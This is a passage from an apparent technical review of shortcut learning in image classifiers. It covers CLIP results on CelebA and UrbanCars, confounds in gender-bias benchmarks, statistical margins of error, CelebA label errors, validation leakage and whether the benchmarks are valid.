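The correlation of 0.48 suggests that size helps on CelebA, but larger models often have better training data too. To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differ only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored on average 2.63 points higher on ImageNet and 0.56 points lower on CelebA's worst group. The CelebA loss is equivalent to one photograph of a blond man, so size made almost no difference there. On UrbanCars the average loss was 4.22 points, but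 the results varied widely, and the larger model did better in almost half of the comparisons.

On UrbanCars, model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when both cues agreed with the type of car, but 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Size may help so little because larger models seem to be better at using the surroundings, which helps only when the surroundings fit the car. The correlations for training set size were almost the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

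The next table shows average results for models trained on some of the datasets. CommonPool is an unfiltered collection that comes in several sizes. DFNDR-2B and DFN-5B contain image-caption pairs that a filtering network selected for quality.

| Training set | Image-caption pairs | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-13M | 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
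| CommonPool-128M | 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool-1B | 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 2.5 billion | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DFNDR-2B | 2 billion | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-5B | 5 billion | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% |

Models trained on more data clearly do better on CelebA, but partly because they are more capable in general. A model that recognises only 3.8% of ImageNet's objects probably can't recognise blond hair reliably on anyone. The study gives no average accuracy on CelebA, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the worst group and the rest narrows. The benefit of more data is less certain for models that are already fairly capable. For models of the same design, training on 2 billion image-caption pairs from LAION instead of 400 million raised worst-group accuracy from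 77.4% to 81.1% in one version and lowered it from 81.9% to 80.3% in another.

Filtering also had different effects on the two benchmarks. Models trained on DFNDR-2B beat those trained on the similarly large CommonCrawl-2.5B by almost 25 points on UrbanCars but by only 0.3 points on CelebA. The models also differ in design, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

A mid-sized SigLIP model had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA, at 89.2%. Group DRO, which trains on labels for hair colour and gender, does about as well. The SigLIP model's worst group was not the 180 blond men, since no number of correct answers out of 180 rounds to 89.2%.

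Sarridis and colleagues attribute the contrast between the benchmarks to the number of misleading cues. CelebA and UrbanCars differ in many other ways, including the target and the use of pasted objects, so the study can't isolate that factor. Captions also affect the results: with 80 caption templates, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

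### Changing one feature inside CLIP

CLIP can also supply the features for a conventionally trained classifier. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* examined one whose target attribute is gender, with beards, blond hair and glasses as incidental attributes. The classifier is a single layer trained on CelebA, so its F1 score of about 0.99 is not a zero-shot result.

The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's image vector as a combination of several thousand features, most of them at or near zero for any one image. They named a feature by finding the word whose CLIP vector was most similar to it. To test a feature's effect on the classifier, they did the following:

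1. Rewrite the vector of a photograph as a combination of features.
2. Increase one feature, such as "bearded", and leave the others alone.
3. Turn the features back into a CLIP vector.
4. Give this vector to the gender classifier and record the new probability.

Increasing the strength of the "bearded" feature moved the prediction strongly towards "man", and increasing "glasses" moved it modestly in the same direction. Increasing "blonde" moved it towards "woman". The paper shows these effects as curves for only one woman and one man. A separate comparison of feature strengths and predictions across CelebA also linked the three features to gender.

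The order fits CelebA, where facial hair is a much surer sign of a man than glasses are. However, the cause could lie in CLIP as well as in the classifier. For a single layer,

change in the logit = increase in the feature × (classifier weights · direction of the feature).

If CLIP learned about beards from web photographs of men, the direction it uses for "bearded" may also include other features typical of men. Editing the image itself has a similar problem when the editing tool changes more than one feature. The researchers use the flattening of the curves as the feature increases to judge how strong each association is, but some flattening is unavoidable because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1.

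### Shortcuts inside gender-bias benchmarks

Other tests measure whether a model treats men and women differently when gender should not matter, for example when it judges whether someone is friendly. Gender is the suspected misleading cue in these tests. But if the men and women appear in different surroundings, the model may be reacting to the surroundings instead.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, checked four collections of photographs used for such tests. They trained classifiers to predict gender from one kind of information at a time, using equal numbers of men and women so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. They shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels to test colour, used only a list of the objects a detector had found to test objects, and blacked out the person to test background.

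| Benchmark | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

Objects alone predict gender fairly well in all four. If the detector also lists clothing, some of that accuracy comes from the person's appearance rather than the surroundings.

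The researchers then altered these features and measured bias again. For CLIP and similar models, they searched a set with equal numbers of men and women for the 1,000 images closest to a neutral caption, such as "A photo of a doctor". The bias score is

MaxSkew = log(share of the more common gender / 0.5),

which is zero if the results are evenly split. When they lightly blurred the backgrounds in PHASE, the average score of CLIP ViT-B/32 rose from 0.18 to 0.25. That is roughly equivalent to a rise from 60% to 64% in the share of the more common gender.

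Blacking out 10% of the objects lowered the bias score in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, and lightly blurring the background raised it in all 20. Objects thus seem to add to the measured bias, while a sharp background seems to hide some of it, perhaps because it gives the model something other than the person to compare with the caption.

For models that answer questions in words, the score is the percentage of "yes" answers for men minus the percentage for women. Light background blur moved LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO-gender from −1.13 to −3.01 percentage points, a change of 166% but only 1.88 points. When the researchers masked objects, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model on FACET to the second most biased. Its score before masking was within 0.1 points of two others, so the original ranking meant little.

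Hirota and colleagues conclude that current scores often reflect a model's response to the surroundings. They point out that changes in lighting, which is only weakly related to gender in most of the benchmarks, had little effect. But their lighting changes were also slight, while black boxes and blur make a photograph look unnatural, and some of the shifts could be a reaction to that. Hidden faces don't explain the shifts, because people still recognised the person's gender in at least 99.5% of the altered images.

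A bias score therefore describes a model on a particular set of photographs, and a low score may not hold on another set. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark without such associations, since many features have no labels and image generators add biases of their own. They recommend reporting how much the score changes when each feature is altered, and suggest combining the two figures:

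combined score = bias × (1 + α × relative change).

In their example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a change of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a change of 50%. The formula gives the first model the better score only if α is greater than 2, so the ranking can depend on the choice of α. Reporting the original score and the score after each alteration avoids the need to choose α and also shows whether the bias went up or down.

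## What the cases share and how far their scores can be trusted

All these experiments test a classifier on faces that follow an association and on faces that break it, then compare its answers. They differ in who set the association, where the conflicting faces come from and how the researchers score the answers.

| Study | Target attribute | Incidental attribute | Correlation in training | Test images | Measure |
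|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen | gender | glasses | strong (at most about 98% of men aligned) | matched and fully flipped | error rate |
| Kim and colleagues | gender, then age | age, then gender | complete | fully flipped, and a general set | accuracy |
| Sagawa and colleagues | blond hair | gender | as in CelebA (55% aligned) | CelebA's test set, by group | worst-group accuracy |
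| *OoD-Bench* | blond hair | gender | 96.2% and 92.4% aligned | balanced | average accuracy |
| Funke and colleagues | gender and smiling | each for the other | 50% to 90% aligned | matched, balanced and flipped | error rate |
| Hu and colleagues | gender | hair colour | strong | matched and flipped | accuracy |
| Achara and colleagues | blond hair | gender | 99.5% aligned | balanced | worst-group accuracy |
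| Lee and colleagues | open mouth and three others | lipstick and three others | complete | all four groups | worst-group accuracy |
| Scimeca and colleagues | none | ethnicity, gender and age | complete | balanced | accuracy for each attribute |
| *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* | gender | glasses | natural (11% of men and 1.4% of women wear them) | the same faces with glasses pasted on | switched predictions |
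| Jung and colleagues | blond hair | gender | as in CelebA | edited pairs and real photographs | changed answers, group gap |
| Sarridis and colleagues | blond hair | gender | unknown (web images) | CelebA's test set, by group | worst-group accuracy |

The measures are not on the same scale. A remedy that gains ten points on a fully flipped set and leaves the score on aligned images unchanged gains only five points on a balanced set, because half of that set is aligned.

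The studies by Funke, Hu and Achara varied the strength of the association and measured how the errors changed. This comparison is better evidence of a shortcut than a single low score, provided the training sets stay the same size. Nobody can repeat the test on a model already trained on billions of web images.

A wrong gender label makes a correct answer count as an error when gender is the target. If the classifier predicts hair instead and gender is the incidental attribute, the wrong label puts the image in the wrong group but doesn't change whether the answer about hair is correct.

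### How far chance can move a score

Test images are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a classifier has an error rate (or accuracy) of p on n independent images, the usual 95% margin is

margin = ±1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

In the glasses experiment, p is 0.3854 and n is 1,120:

1.96 × √(0.3854 × 0.6146 / 1,120) = 0.029, or about 2.9 percentage points.

The network's error rate on an unlimited supply of such images probably lies between 35.7% and 41.4%. On the hair benchmark, a classifier with standard training correctly classifies about 47% of the 180 blond men, with a margin of 7.3 points, or a range of about 40% to 54%.

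Neither margin of error is large enough to change the main findings, which rest on differences of 35 to 40 points. But sampling error could change the rankings of the best remedies, because the leading methods on this benchmark score between 85% and 91%, and the margin on 180 men is 4.4 points at 90% accuracy.

Testing two methods on the same photographs makes the comparison more precise, because only the photographs on which they disagree affect the difference in their scores. For example, one method might get eight more blond men right than the other, a lead of 4.4 points. If they disagree on ten men and the better method is right on nine, the margin of error on the lead is about 3.4 points. If they disagree on twenty and the better method is right on fourteen, the margin is 4.8 points and the lead could be luck. Published averages do not show how often the methods disagree, so researchers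 would have to release the individual predictions.

The formula also requires the images to be independent, but CelebA has about twenty photographs of each person. A network that fails on one picture of a blond actor will often fail on another picture of him. With m photographs of each person and a correlation r between the results on them, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × r). If, to take invented numbers, there were four photographs of each person and the correlation were 0.5, the margin would grow from 7.3 points to 11.5.

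*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) recommends bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new test set from the old one, allowing repeats, and recording how much the score varies. For faces, it would make sense to draw people instead of photographs. When the paper compared network designs by how strongly they exaggerated associations between gender and other attributes, the intervals around the scores were too wide to rank the designs, but changing the ratio between common and rare groups made a clear difference.

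Many papers report an interval that measures only the variation between training runs. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) trains each method on CelebA five times and calculates a 95% interval from the spread of the five results. This interval doesn't account for the choice of test images, since all five networks are tested on the same blond men. With only five runs, the multiplier should also be 2.78 instead of 1.96, which would make the intervals about 40% wider.

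Measuring an accuracy near 50% to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 1,070 independent images. CelebA has roughly 1,750 images of blond men in all, so a test group that large would have to use images from the training set.

### What else changes when the association flips

Reversing one association also changes several others, because a researcher who selects women with glasses also selects other traits common among those women. Park and He clustered CelebA's attributes by how strongly they correlate. Glasses were in the same cluster as "Male", grey hair, baldness, double chins and neckties, while blond hair was grouped with wavy hair, youth, make-up and earrings.

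Hats and baldness are tied to hair colour because someone without visible hair can hardly be labelled "blond", so bald people and many people in hats are in the "dark-haired" groups. Among the 10,136 duplicate images that *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* examined, 3.0% are labelled as showing baldness and 2.7% as showing hats. Images of bald people and people in hats may be easy for a hair classifier, and the group of blond men has almost none of them, which could explain part of the gap between blond and dark-haired men.

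Correlation is a poor guide to whether rare attributes are related. If 3% of images show a hat, 15% show blond hair and none show both, the correlation is only −0.07. So although hats form their own cluster in Park and He's analysis, they may still be related to hair colour.

One remedy is to reweight the test images so that an accompanying attribute, such as age, is equally common in the groups being compared. Suppose a gender classifier misclassifies 50% of older women with glasses and 30% of younger ones. If 60% of the women with glasses are older, their overall error rate is 42%. If only 20% of the women without glasses are older, reweighting the women with glasses to match that share lowers their error rate to 34%. The eight-point difference is due to age. Reweighting works only for labelled attributes.

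*Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes misleading parts of an image, such as a background, from misleading attributes of the object, such as its colour. Its method cuts out parts and recombines them across images. Glasses and hats are close to being parts, so an editor can add them to any face, but apparent age and gender involve the whole face, so a mask can't isolate them.

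They also found that a network does not always prefer the misleading part. A method that maps influential regions indicated that, on the benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water, a network with standard training put more weight on the bird than on the background. On pictures that combine a digit with an object, it put more weight on the misleading digit. An association in the training set is therefore only a reason to test for a shortcut. When several cues occur together, a low flipped score is not enough to tell which one is responsible.

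### Separating hard images from a learned shortcut

Conflicting images may be harder for any classifier. The best safeguard is a second network trained without the association and tested on the same images, as with Achara's balanced model. The part of the gap that the training association explains is then

(aligned − conflicting accuracy of the biased network) − (aligned − conflicting accuracy of the control).

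If a biased network scores 98% on aligned images and 60% on conflicting ones, its gap is 38 points. If a control scores 95% and 85%, its gap is 10, so the association accounts for 28 points of the biased network's gap.

The glasses experiment has no such control, so its gap of 36.5 points is a combined effect. Someone could still build one, because CelebA's training split has enough women with glasses for a balanced set of about 8,660 images. That is half the size of the original training set, so the biased network would also need retraining on the smaller number of images.

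### Wrong labels weigh most in rare groups

*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* measured label quality in three ways. Two people independently labelled 1,000 images. The researchers then looked for contradictory labels in 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph of the same face. Finally, the researchers compared CelebA's labels with a consensus of two annotators for the twelve attributes on which the two people agreed at least 95% of the time.

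| Attribute | Disagreements in 1,000 images | Contradictions in 5,068 pairs | "Yes" labels that are wrong | "No" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Hat | 14 | 12 | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | not audited | not audited |
| Lipstick | 133 | 159 | not audited | not audited |
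| Smiling | 141 | 196 | not audited | not audited |
| Young | 169 | 190 | not audited | not audited |

The count for smiling corresponds to 86% agreement. This contradicts the figure of over 95% in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, so the smiling labels in Funke's experiment are less reliable than that paper suggests. The gender labels are reliable.

A label can have a low error rate overall but a much higher one in a small group. The audit's figure implies that about 316 of the 10,521 training images labelled "glasses" show none, or show them pushed up on the head. If these errors fall on men and women in proportion to their numbers in the whole training set, they make up 1.6% of the men labelled with glasses but 8.5% of the women. Wrong "Male" labels affect the flipped test on gender and glasses more directly. If 4.2% of these labels are wrong, about 24 of the 560 men without glasses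 would look like women to the annotators. If the network called all 24 women, they would contribute two points to its error rate of 38.54%.

For blond hair, each contradictory pair contains one wrong label, so at least 1.1% of the labels in that sample are wrong. Nobody has measured the rate among men, but random errors can hardly account for much more than a tenth of the blond men's labels in the test set. The best remedies match about 90% of those labels, and random errors are unpredictable.

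A network can learn labelling errors that follow a pattern. A classifier that judged every mouth correctly would match only about 79% of CelebA's "closed" labels, but DivDis scored at least 85.6% in every group on that task. It seems to have learned the labellers' habits along with the attribute, perhaps by treating slightly parted lips as closed.

Broader estimates sound more alarming but reveal little about the glasses or gender labels. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels, and doubts that the dataset is suitable as a general benchmark for rare classes. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) found 15 mislabelled images in a random 100, which would mean about 30,000 in the whole dataset. But each image has 40 labels, so if errors were independent,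 an error rate of just 1% per label would affect a third of the images. A human check in *MAAD-Face* (2020) is more relevant, because most of the wrong CelebA labels it found were "yes" labels, which make rare attributes look more common than they are.

Some errors are in the identity labels. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found different people merged under one name, such as Jennifer Lopez and Jennifer Driver. A later clean-up of the identities kept 197,477 of the 202,599 images. CoRe, which penalises a classifier for scoring photographs of the same person differently, would treat two such people as one.

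Correcting a whole dataset takes far more work than correcting a test. For the audit, researchers checked 60,858 images by hand to correct only the open-mouth label. Two people could relabel 180 blond men, or the 1,120 flipped images with and without glasses, in a few hours. They would need a third option for faces that do not show the answer, which the audit also recommends.

### What the choice of settings gives away

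Every remedy has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the moment to stop training. Researchers often choose them by worst-group accuracy on validation images. This requires knowing the misleading cue in advance, having labelled images that conflict with it, and deciding that accuracy on those images matters most. A method that needs no group labels in training may still need all of this to choose its settings. *Just Train Twice* lost about 40 points on the hair benchmark when Lee and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy instead. *OoD-Bench* uses images with the same balance as the test set for selection, which reveals similar information.

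The sample of validation images can matter as much as the method. *Subpopulation-Aware Generative Enhancement* (2026) corrects a classifier with a small balanced set of held-out images. On CelebA, it scored 62.8% with a set of real photographs and up to 82.6% with a set of generated ones. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the generated set being more finely balanced. They also balanced the real set by randomly discarding most images from the large groups, so the result depended on which images were left. Deep feature reweighting normally repeats the draw to reduce this dependence, but they left that step out. The 62.8% is therefore not a fair score for real photographs, because a single random draw is unreliable.

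Picking the best of many settings also inflates the reported score, because the highest score is partly luck. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 85% and their errors are independent, the highest score on 180 validation images will be about four points too high on average. With ten images, the excess is about 14 points. Testing the chosen setting on separate images removes this inflation, but it doesn't correct a poor choice of setting.

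*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* argues that earlier evaluations overestimated how well the remedies work because their validation sets contained many conflicting images. It describes a substitute called feedback accuracy. A program edits images until the classifier changes its answer, and a person or a trusted model judges whether the target attribute really changed. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits that pass. It requires no group labels, but it depends on the quality of the edits and takes someone time to judge them.

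A comparison should at least list the labels each method used, both for training and for choosing its settings. A researcher could also choose the settings on one pair of attributes, such as smiling and gender, and test on another pair.

### Do the benchmarks agree with each other?

That last suggestion works only if results carry over between benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports that they often do not. Across published results for 22 methods, worst-group accuracies on CelebA and on the bird benchmark, Waterbirds, were only mildly correlated. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

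They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Standard training must fail on it, so that accuracy differs widely between groups.
- Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- It should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

The third criterion requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one network in the standard way and another with each image weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks assign to the correct labels in the worst group:

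K = log [probability of the labels under the reweighted network / probability under the standard network].

A high K means that removing the incentive to use the shortcut helps a great deal. For a single image, a K of 2.39 would mean that the reweighted network assigns the right answer about eleven times the probability that the network without reweighting does. Unlike a plain correlation, K also depends on how easily the network can learn each attribute. When the researchers strengthened the association in CelebA, K rose as expected.

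| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (blond hair and gender) | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement falls as the difference in K grows, so a higher value is better.

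CelebA passes all three criteria and has the highest K of the eleven benchmarks compared, while ImageNetBG fails all three criteria. CelebA's result on the third criterion is the least secure of its three, because it depends on only a few other benchmarks, none of which has a K close to 2.39.

Bell and colleagues advise engineers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the closest benchmark. For CelebA, following this advice leads to a method with 87.4% worst-group accuracy. Choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks leads to Group DRO, with 87.2%, and using only the valid benchmarks leads to resampling, with 85.4%. On 180 blond men, these differences amount to at most four photographs. The closest benchmark led to the best choice for five of eight datasets, which is encouraging but could be luck.

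No one seems to have replied directly to the study, and researchers still use the benchmark. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) tests its method on balanced and shifted versions of coloured digits, but it uses CelebA only with the original association because the standard dataset has no other version.

### Is a full reversal realistic?

Few classifiers will ever be used on a population in which nearly all the women wear glasses and hardly any of the men do, so a critic can fairly say that a flipped score predicts performance in a situation that will not occur.

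Ordinary shifts, however, can hide a shortcut. If the share of aligned images falls from 95% to 85%, the network with 98% accuracy on aligned images and 60% on conflicting ones drops only from 96.1% to 92.3% overall. An engineer could easily attribute that drop to a new camera, but the error rate on conflicting faces is 40% whatever the mix. A full reversal makes this weakness obvious. Engineers can then use the accuracies on aligned and conflicting images to calculate the expected score for any realistic mix.

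The critic's point is stronger when researchers use flipped scores to choose a remedy. A method that overcorrects can score highest on the flipped set but make more mistakes than other methods in a population where the association mostly holds. The choice should depend on the expected mix of groups and on how much an error in each group matters.

Another complaint is that the tasks are too narrow. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) objects that benchmarks such as CelebA test one task with groups known in advance. It collected questions about varied images that models trained on both pictures and text get wrong because of misleading cues. The best model it tested scored 37.9% on these questions. Such a collection can reveal cues that nobody thought to label, but it can't show how errors depend on the strength of an association in training, because nobody controls the models' training data.

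Bell and colleagues add that some failures have little to do with shortcuts. Image classifiers do worse on household objects from non-Western regions, but K is low for Dollar Street, a dataset of photographs of such objects. Methods built to remove shortcuts may not suit this kind of failure.

### The objection to predicting gender

Some researchers reject the gender labels themselves. A face does not reveal a person's gender identity, and a yes/no label cannot represent non-binary people. Park and He warn that such categories reinforce the idea that identity is visible. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* calls many of CelebA's categories subjective or harmful. CelebA passed Bell and colleagues' own criteria for a benchmark, but they hold that nobody should use it as one because pairing hair colour with a binary gender label could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming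 people.

One reply is that the test needs only consistent labels, because it measures whether a network's agreement with the labels collapses when the correlation between glasses and gender is reversed. This can be measured even if a label records only a stranger's impression. "Male" is the most consistent of CelebA's 40 labels across duplicate images.

Consistent labels can still contain the shortcut. If the labellers took short hair or missing make-up as a sign of a man, they would still give two copies of the same photograph the same label, and a network that used the same shortcut would get credit for it. This is a greater worry for hair length and make-up than for glasses.

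The reply also doesn't address the ethical objection that a benchmark for gender prediction encourages people to build gender predictors. Using gender only as the incidental attribute avoids this problem but still requires gender labels. Researchers can study shortcuts without those labels by choosing other pairs of attributes. The test with glasses as the target and JPEG quality as the cue, for example, produced one of the largest drops.

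### Face4FairShifts

*Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of these problems with a broader test set of 100,000 faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The photographs include 30,000 from CelebA. At least three people gave each image 42 yes/no labels, the majority decided each label, and a separate team of five checked samples. The strength of the associations between attributes varies by style.

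In the main test, a network trains on three styles and classifies the fourth. With gender as the target, standard training averaged 79.0% over the four held-out styles, and the best method, MBDG, reached 85.3%. Group DRO scored 55.8%, and two other remedies scored about 51% and 46%. On FairFace, a set of photographs in which the held-out images show a different ethnic group, standard training scored 87.9%, but those three methods did almost as badly as they had on the styles. Scores so close to guessing on a yes/no label suggest that training itself went wrong, so they are weak evidence against the methods.

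A lower score on sketches does not show that a network learned a shortcut, because the drawing style changes along with the associations. Lin and colleagues report correlations without their signs, and they invert any ratio above 1 when they compare how common an attribute is in two groups. An association that reverses between photographs and cartoons would therefore look the same in their published statistics as one that does not. To turn the collection into a flipped test, a researcher would have to count the four groups within each style and select images so that only the association changes.
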